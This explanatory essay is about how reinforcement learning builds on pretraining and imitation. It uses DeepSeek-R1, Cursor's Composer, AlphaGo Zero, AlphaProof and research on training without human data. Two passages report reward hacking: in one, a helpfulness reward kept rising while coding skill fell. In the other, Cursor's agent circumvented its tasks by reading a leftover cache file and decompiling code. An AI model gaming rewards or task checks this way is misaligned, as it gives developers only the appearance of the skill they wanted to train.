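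The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. It was also poor at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages to correct these problems. In the table, the instruction score is the percentage of requests for which the model followed the formatting rules. The open-ended score is the percentage of comparisons its replies won, as judged by a language model. The last column is a rating on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions.

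| Stage | AIME | Instructions | Open-ended requests | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6 | – | – | – |
| R1-Zero (RL on the base model) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 1,444 |
| R1 after imitating a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 1,534 |
| R1 after RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 1,687 |
| R1 after imitating 800,000 selected answers | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 1,746 |
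| R1 after the final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 2,029 |

For the first stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it to imitate a few thousand readable solutions. The solutions were based on correct attempts by R1-Zero. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The model became much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was 19 points below R1-Zero's, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. R1's use of "I" in its reasoning also comes from this stage. The original paper warns that the lively style reflects DeepSeek's design and might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

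RL on reasoning then recovered 15 of the 19 points. This time the reward included the share of words in the right language, which kept the reasoning readable. In a test on a smaller model, this extra reward slightly lowered programming scores.

In the next stage, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct and readable solutions, mostly by sampling from the model it had just trained, and added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then went back to the base model and trained it to imitate these examples. This new copy scored 78.1% on the AIME, about the same as R1-Zero, without ever receiving a reward. DeepSeek had needed RL to find the solutions, but it could then train a new copy to solve similar problems by imitation alone.

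The final RL stage combined checked answers with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and brought the largest gain on open-ended requests. DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming. The gain on open-ended requests calls for caution because the helpfulness model had learned from another language model's comparisons, which used the prompt format of Arena-Hard, one of the tests on which R1 then improved most.

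Pretraining supplied the knowledge and the first rough solutions, and RL made correct solutions much more common. The supervised stages made the reasoning readable and extended the model to tasks without a checkable answer.

### How the recipe has changed

Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and RL called mid-training. The model still predicts the next token, but from a narrower selection of text. This selection is heavy in mathematics, code and science, and the stage has become routine, according to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*. Microsoft AI (2026) used it to prepare the model MAI-Thinking-1 for RL. Cursor, the code-editor company, similarly built its programming model Composer 2 in stages. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, continued pretraining it with an emphasis on code, and then used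 RL. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, the better the model had become at predicting text, the better it performed after RL.

DeepSeek has changed the other end of the process. For its 2026 models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trains more than ten specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, each with some imitation followed by GRPO. It then combines them in a single student by on-policy distillation, which works like the self-distillation described earlier except that the teachers are separate models. Training reduces

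$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is the weight given to that specialist. At each position, the specialist supplies a probability for every one of more than 100,000 possible tokens. Distillation replaced an RL stage in which one model practised all the subjects together, and DeepSeek reports that it avoids the loss of performance such mixing often causes. The finished model therefore learns its skills by matching other models, although those models learned them from reward.

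DeepSeek has also stopped using separate reward models for tasks that no program can check. The model being trained grades its own attempts using a rubric, and RL improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek needs only a small number of human judgements for this, but a model that grades its own work could fail to notice the kinds of mistakes it makes.

Cursor combines reward and distillation in one training stage. Its programming agent can write hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single attempt, which makes credit assignment hard. For example, the agent might try to use a tool that does not exist, get an error and then carry on successfully. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the turn where the agent made the mistake. For that turn only, the model without the hint learns from the model with it, while the ordinary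 reward still covers the whole attempt.

### Experiments that separate the stages

It is hard to know what RL added to a model trained on trillions of tokens, because nobody knows exactly which skills were in the text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty by training 100-million-parameter models only on artificial word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required, and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

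Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, RL raised the success rate for a single attempt but never the share solved within 128 attempts. Before RL, the model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations. RL on these problems raised the share solved within 128 attempts by up to 42%, and it also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not bring such gains.

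This partly settles the dispute over whether RL gives a model abilities its base model lacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers who found no new abilities had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers thoroughly, while those who found some had used unfamiliar tasks.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data covered a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Any pretraining problems about that setting were the simplest kind, with two operations each. Half of the later RL training used the new setting, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, RL worked even on the hardest problems.

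The 1% figure may not apply to other models. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million of 10 billion tokens, and the result cannot show whether a much larger model would need the same percentage or the same number of tokens.

The third experiment divided a fixed budget of computation between mid-training and RL. In RL, the model made six attempts at each question, with up to 2,048 tokens in each. By the researchers' formula, practising one question this way cost as much as

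$$\tfrac{5}{3} \times 6 \times 2048 = 20{,}480$$

tokens of mid-training. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. For new problems of the same difficulty, the best use of the budget was mostly mid-training with a little RL. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to spend most of the budget on RL, after enough mid-training to prepare the model. A combination of the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

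Two other projects give similar results with ordinary text. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to versions of a model saved at various points during pretraining. On school-level word problems, RL could match training on worked solutions, even though the model saw only its own attempts and whether they were correct. NVIDIA's *Front-Loading Reasoning* trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the amount of reasoning in the pretraining data. Including reasoning data at this stage raised later scores on expert-level tests by up to 19%, and models that missed it could not make up the difference by imitating worked solutions afterwards. RL can thus replace some worked examples, but a model still needs good pretraining.

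According to 张, Beren Millidge estimated on Patel's podcast in September 2026 that mid-training on synthetic reasoning brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and it is unclear what the 80% is a percentage of. An average could also hide large differences between tasks. Charlie O'Neill said in the same conversation that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during RL.

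### How much of the computation goes to RL?

Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, the later stages of R1 took 41,000, and preparing the examples took 5,000. The total of 147,000 hours cost about $294,000 at rental prices. Pretraining the base model took 2.66 million hours on the same kind of chip, according to DeepSeek's technical report, so turning it into R1 added only about 5.5% to the computing time.

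Other general models had similar shares at the time. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated that Alibaba's Qwen models were using about 5% as much computation after pretraining as during it. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro below 5% when it was released, and said Google had increased the share for Gemini 3. These outside estimates include all training after pretraining, not just RL.

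Cursor's models are at the other extreme. The company used 20 times as much RL for Composer 1.5 as for its predecessor, on the same pretrained model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that training after pretraining took more computation than pretraining itself. For Composer 2, only about a quarter of the total computation went into the base model, according to a Cursor executive cited in eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart published by Cursor in which the base model's share fell to 15% for Composer 2.5. If so, Cursor used almost six times as much computation as Moonshot had used for the base model. But the remaining 85% includes continued pretraining on code, so RL's share is less than 85%.

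The published figures range from a few per cent for general models in 2025 to well over half for a specialised programming model in 2026. Part of the difference is that Cursor started with someone else's finished base model and had only one kind of task to practise. RL's share seems to be growing, although its exact size is less clear. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies such as Meta and Apple, was working mostly on RL by February 2026.

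Counting operations also understates how much chip time RL takes, because the model writes its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and RL 5% to 20%. At the middle of both ranges, an operation in RL takes twice as long, so an RL stage with 10% as many operations as pretraining would need 20% as much chip time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Toby Ord, argues that there is little data on how RL improves with scale and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. RL's share of computation may therefore be small as much because the method has become more efficient as because it matters less.

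### The same division of labour in games, proofs and robots

AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2019, was built in the same way as language models. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and command armies in real time. There are about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, so an untrained agent would be very unlikely to build a useful army by chance. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, after which it was better than about 84% of ranked players. It then trained with RL against a league of other agents, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses. The final version was better than 99.8% of ranked players.

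Human games remained important during RL. A KL penalty held AlphaStar close to the imitator's play, and extra rewards encouraged it to follow the order in which human players had constructed their buildings and units. These kept it from forgetting strategies that only pay off late in a game. (Go is easier in this respect, and AlphaGo Zero learned it without human games.)

AlphaProof, the subject of another *Nature* paper by DeepMind in 2025, adds a perfect checker. Its network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from steps in proofs people had written in the formal language Lean. A second model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible steps, and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad,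 it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. For each of these three, it generated many easier or related versions and practised on them for two to three days.

Each part of AlphaProof did something the others could not. Pretraining made sensible steps likely enough for the search to find some proofs, and Lean checked those proofs so that the system learned only from the valid ones. RL used them to improve the system's guesses about what to try next. People supplied the early proofs and also the problems, because 80 million random statements would mostly have been trivial or pointless.

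Robots need pretraining even more, because each attempt takes real time and can break things. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a robot model that learns first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People step in to correct some of its mistakes. A value function estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and these estimates are used to label each action as better or worse than expected. The model learns to produce either kind of action depending on the label, and in use it is given the "better" label. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

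Kyle Vedder, a researcher in robot learning, expects robotics to follow the path of language models. The comparison holds for the order of the stages, but robots have no supply of training data comparable to the internet's text, and they cannot make thousands of attempts at once from exactly the same starting position.

### What reward adds to imitation

Demonstrations show what experts do in the situations they get into. Suppose a robot copying a barista has a 1% chance at each step of making a slip the barista never made, such as tilting the cup too far. If the robot cannot recover from situations it has never seen, its chance of completing 100 steps is only 37%. RL lets it practise in the situations that its own mistakes create. If this reduces unrecovered slips to 0.1% per step, the chance of finishing rises to 90%. People can provide some of the same experience by taking over when the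 robot errs, as they did for π\*0.6, but this requires someone to watch the robot.

Imitation also copies everything in a demonstration, including the pauses. A reward for finishing quickly favours attempts without pauses, which probably explains part of the gain in π\*0.6's successes per hour. Learning from reward can also make a system better than its teachers. AlphaStar went from the top sixth of human players to the top 0.2%, and R1-Zero reached its AIME score without any solutions to copy.

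But a model can learn from its mistakes without a reward. DeepSeek-V4's student also learns from its own attempts, which the specialists correct. The specialists had no better model to correct them, so they had to learn from reward. RL is hardest to replace in cases like this, when nobody knows yet how to do a task better.

### What RL depends on

The other stages have to supply a policy that sometimes succeeds. Pretraining gave R1-Zero a starting policy that scored 15.6% on the AIME, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even a small amount of training on text was enough to make RL work.

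RL also needs a reward that the model cannot easily cheat. Cursor created 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, including some in which the model had to rewrite a deleted feature. As the model improved, it found ways around the task. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's details. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Both workarounds were impressive programming, but not the skill Cursor wanted to train.

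Finally, practice has to be quick to repeat. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. On a benchmark of repairing real software, R1's lead was much smaller, at 49.2% to 42.0%. DeepSeek explains that it had used little RL on software engineering because running the tests took too long.

Companies now spend a lot to remove this limit. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. They also describe a public project that tried to turn 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs into tasks. A change was usable only if at least one test failed before it and all the tests that had failed passed after it. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the proposed changes. Someone usually has to build the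 material for RL, whereas pretraining could use text people had already written for other reasons.

### Is RL only a finishing step?

RL is arguably a minor step. It took a few per cent of the computation for DeepSeek-R1, and a tiny adapter can hold much of what a model learns from it. O'Neill also says that RL changes a model's parameters too little to add much new knowledge.

Yet RL was responsible for some of the largest recent gains. RL alone raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all of the improvement over 18 months came from later training and more RL. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Interconnects' *Crafting a good reasoning model* accepts it only "if you believe" Dylan Patel. Even if it is true, later training includes new examples to imitate as well as RL, so the improvement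 cannot all be credited to RL.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. The knowledge a stage adds, the computation it uses and the improvement it brings can differ greatly in size. A learner driver who knows every rule of the road may need only a few hours of practice, but cannot drive without them.

There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between pretraining and RL. The model scored 15.6% on the AIME before RL and 77.9% after it. But without pretraining, RL would have had no readable solutions to reward, and the score would have stayed near zero. Removing either stage would lose most of the final score, so most of it could be credited to either one.

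Millidge's 80% is further complicated because much synthetic reasoning comes from models already trained with RL. Kourabi and Patel report that companies save the attempts their agents make during RL and use them in mid-training for later models. DeepSeek-R1 reused RL output within a single project. The copy of the base model that imitated 800,000 selected answers reached 78.1% on the AIME, and the final RL stage added 1.7 points. Counting by stage attributes 97% of the gain over the base model to imitation and 3% to RL. But an earlier round of RL had produced most of the reasoning that the copy imitated, so this count credits imitation with solutions that RL had found.

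## Could reward replace the human data in that system?

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known case in which reward replaced human data. The early versions of AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through RL. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, trained for several months and beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random moves, played only against itself, and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day, and then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

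That score exaggerates the effect of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. But it won two fairer comparisons as well. In the first, its opponent was an identical network that DeepMind had trained to predict human moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. In the second, a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and some hand-designed features.

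AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. A search then simulates 1,600 continuations and produces better move probabilities, $\pi_a$. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training reduces

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is +1 if the player goes on to win and −1 otherwise. The network thus learns to see at once what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

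Go made this loop possible in three ways. First, the program had the exact rules, so it could simulate any continuation without error. Search used these simulations to raise the final network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. With a gap that large, the weaker player would expect to win about one game in 200,000. Second, every game had a clear result. DeepMind replaced the usual human scoring rules during training because they are ambiguous when a game stops early. Third, self-play provided an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, from random beginner to superhuman.

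In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding. DeepMind later succeeded at protein folding with AlphaFold, which learned from structures that people had measured in laboratories. Everything a Go player needs to know follows from the rules, so an agent with enough computation can work it out. A protein's shape follows from physics, but nobody had a simulator fast and accurate enough for an agent to learn from it as it can from the rules of Go. Other knowledge, such as the English word for snow, doesn't follow from any rules, so an agent can't work it out through computation alone.

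### Rewards for predicting human text

Some researchers have tried to bring reward into pretraining. LeCun compared RL to a single cherry on top of a cake, whereas *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "cherry cake". The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next and predicts the next token. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it does not, so any document can supply both the problems and their answers.

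The experiment started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and trained it further on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Its accuracy on the hardest tokens to predict rose from 20.43% to 23.75%. After ordinary RLVR, the model scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the same model without the extra training.

Learning from text this way takes a lot of computation for the information gained. An attempt can be about 8,000 tokens long and yields at most one bit, while ordinary pretraining gets about 3 bits from each token, by Ord's estimate. Dong and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping tokens that a small model could predict easily. A model with random parameters would almost never receive the reward.

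*RLP*, from NVIDIA, uses a more informative reward. In the method of Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, the model writes a short thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$, and the reward is the amount by which the thought raised that token's log-probability:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without using a thought. If the copy gives the right token a 10% chance and the thought raises this to 40%, the reward is 2 bits. A thought that lowers the chance to 5% earns −1 bit, so the model no longer has to guess the token exactly to learn from a thought.

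With this training, the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.32% to 36.03%. Ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.85%. Because thinking takes extra computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much text to equalize the computation used, and RLP still did better.

A 12-billion-parameter model improved far more, from 42.81% to 61.32%, but later training would have supplied much of that gain anyway. On the science tests, the model with RLP was initially 23 points ahead of the version without it. After both went through the same supervised training and RLVR, the lead was under 6 points, which is still useful.

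Neither method replaces human data. Each computes its reward by comparing the model's output with something a person wrote, so removing the text would remove the reward. Both start with a pretrained model. This matters in RLP because it rewards a thought only if the model can use it to predict the text better, and an untrained model's thoughts would be noise. These methods change how a model learns from human text, which may be a valuable improvement in its own right.

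### Tasks that a model sets for itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes a different human contribution, the practice problems. One model both invents programming tasks and solves them. In each task, it has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. Running the programs in Python provides the correct answers.

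The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. For inventing a task that the solver gets right a share $\bar{r}$ of the time, the model earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the solver solves in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and one that it always or never solves gives no reward. This keeps the tasks close to the limit of the model's ability, much as self-play kept AlphaGo Zero's opponents close to its own strength. Tasks with a 50% success rate are the most informative, but the reward favours harder ones.

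Zhao and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter programming model only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although this training used only code. The final average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its kind, which had been trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people.

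However, "zero" refers only to the practice problems. The algorithm still requires a pretrained model, and the gains depended heavily on which model was used. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from RL on human-chosen mathematics problems. A network with random parameters could write a valid program only by luck, so it would have almost nothing to practise on.

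Relying on Python for feedback also limits what such a model can learn. The model can use Python to check whether a sorting program works, but not to find out which drugs interact or why a customer is angry. Tasks it sets itself can improve its reasoning without new human data, but it can learn new facts about the world only by observing the world or from people who have observed it.

### Does pretraining hold reasoning back?

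*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for starting with reward. Han and colleagues argue that imitating human text makes models worse reasoners than they could be. Most text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them, and a model can often predict the next token from superficial patterns. From examples such as 5 + 3 = 8, it may learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. They think such habits leave a model with a mediocre way of reasoning that later RL cannot correct, and they see AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as a precedent for starting from scratch.

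To test reasoning separately from memory, the researchers asked six language models to do simple tasks in two obscure programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has eight commands, and programs in Befunge can run in any direction across a grid. The prompts explained the rules and included examples. Average accuracy was about 12% in Brainf\*\*k and 29% in Befunge, although these models find the same tasks easy in Python. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with much more RL than the others, copied a five-character string in Brainf\*\*k 95% of the time, while the next best model did so 9% of the time. But o1 sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time, and it had no clear advantage over the other models in Befunge.

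A later test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), found the same weakness in newer models. It set 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but the highest score in any obscure language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in a version of Befunge, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running its program. That figure may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra came out later and scores on unfamiliar games rose quickly in 2026.

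These results show that the models' programming skill depended heavily on how familiar the language was. They are weaker evidence against pretraining, because the languages are awkward by design and people find them hard too. The tests also didn't include a model trained from scratch on reward. o1's lead in Brainf\*\*k came from adding RL to a pretrained model, which is the approach Han and colleagues want to replace.

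Their second experiment does make this comparison, in Go on a small 9×9 board. One agent learned from reward alone. The other first learned to imitate games by top players, then trained with RL under a KL penalty that kept its play close to that of the imitation stage. The agent without human data won 66% of the games between them when the penalty was weak and 92% when it was strong, which suggests that the penalty caused much of the other agent's disadvantage. Han and colleagues accept that both agents could end up equally good with no penalty and unlimited training.

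Whether RL on a language model needs the KL penalty depends on the reward. They reply that it does, because otherwise the model drifts into gibberish that scores well. But an exact check on the answer leaves less room for such gibberish than a learned reward model does. Dong and colleagues used no KL penalty in 1,000 updates, and their model improved.

In a third experiment, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters had to pick which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one. It scored 89% on test questions before further training and 93% after RL. When it was trained to imitate answers without working before RL, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test. It had learned to answer immediately, so RL had no reasoning to improve. This is a good reason to avoid training on answers without working, but both versions started from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero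 was also pretrained, although it skipped training on worked solutions.

Han and colleagues call it infeasible to teach an untrained model English by reward, so they propose starting with artificial games that use a few symbols. The model would move on to harder games with more symbols as it learned to reason. Developers would then keep the network's middle layers and train new input and output layers for natural language. Facts would be stored in a separate memory that the model learned to search.

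Han and colleagues give two reasons to think the skills might transfer. Training on code before ordinary text seems to help language models, and even a network whose middle layers are random can learn some simple algorithms if its input and output layers are trained. Both reasons are suggestive at best, since people wrote much of the code, and simple algorithms are much less complex than legal advice. Han and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen games could trap a model just as text does. Under their plan, people would still supply most of the facts in the memory, so reward would replace human data for teaching reasoning but not for much of the knowledge.

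### Two companies that want to start from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to reach superintelligence through RL, and in April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Adshead (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*) calls it an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners". The plan needs a lot of computation, and Stanciuc (2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*) reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

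Kahn's September article covers the company's funding, staff and aims but mentions no research results. The published case for its approach is therefore mostly Silver's earlier work, including AlphaGo Zero and the argument that reward is enough. Three of the company's six new "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar and know first-hand how hard it is to do without human data, because AlphaStar needed human games to get started in StarCraft II.

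Richard Sutton is taking a different approach to a similar goal. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of new ideas, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Oak Lab wants to build an agent that learns continually from its own experience on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In their podcast with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed said they were aiming for a trillion parameters on that much power and called synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton estimated that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence.

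The company takes its name from Sutton's design, OaK, which stands for "options and knowledge". In RL, an option is a skill that runs for many steps, such as walking to the door, plus a rule for when to stop. The knowledge is a model of what each option leads to. An agent with both can plan a sequence of skills without simulating every small movement. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes a talk in which Sutton said such a model should be able to answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

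The agent would also set its own subproblems. Suppose an OaK agent, like a baby, notices that a rattle sometimes makes a noise. It would turn "the rattle is making a noise" into a feature and practise a skill for making that happen. It would then learn what the skill leads to and could use it in plans. UNREAL, the maze agent, also practised controlling what it saw, but its designers had chosen the pixel grid for it. Sutton wants the agent to choose all of its subproblems itself, because he thinks building in what people have already discovered holds AI back in the long run.

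In the same talk, Sutton said he considers OaK's design complete in theory but that nobody can build it yet. He also said AGI may take 5, 10 or 20 years. One missing piece is a large network that can learn throughout its life, since the experiments with continual backpropagation used small ones. OaK is still a research plan, and there is no complete agent to test.

### What result would show that human data is unnecessary?

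The match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master is a good model for a test. Two systems would use the same learning method and the same amount of computation, but only the first would have human data. The second would start with random parameters, and its rewards could not come from a judge model or a teacher trained on human text. Its developers would have to list everything they had built into it, as DeepMind did for Go. The second system would have to match the first across many kinds of task, including some unlike anything in its training.

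A system trained with no human data would fail any exam written in English, however intelligent it was, so a fair comparison needs tasks without words, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. If an agent trained from scratch in simulated worlds learned these games as efficiently as people do, without practising on similar ones, that would be strong evidence that general problem-solving does not need human text. AdA came closest to this, but only within one family of games.

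A weaker test would let an untrained agent learn English from people in its environment. Success would show that developers don't need a huge collection of text, though the agent would still be learning from humans. The result would have little practical use if the agent needed 30 billion conversations.

A cheaper experiment could build on Han and colleagues' proposal. Developers could use reward to train one model on artificial games, then train it on a fixed amount of text. They could train a second model in the usual way on the same text, with the same total computation. If the first model was better at programming in a language neither had seen, reward would have replaced part of what pretraining now does for reasoning.

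Failure in any of these tests would be harder to interpret, because more computation might change the result. In Go, the network trained on human moves was ahead at first but lost its lead within a day. Researchers could therefore repeat the comparison at several scales and see whether the advantage of human data shrinks. Even if it does, training without human data might pull ahead only with more computation than anyone would pay for, given that the text already exists.
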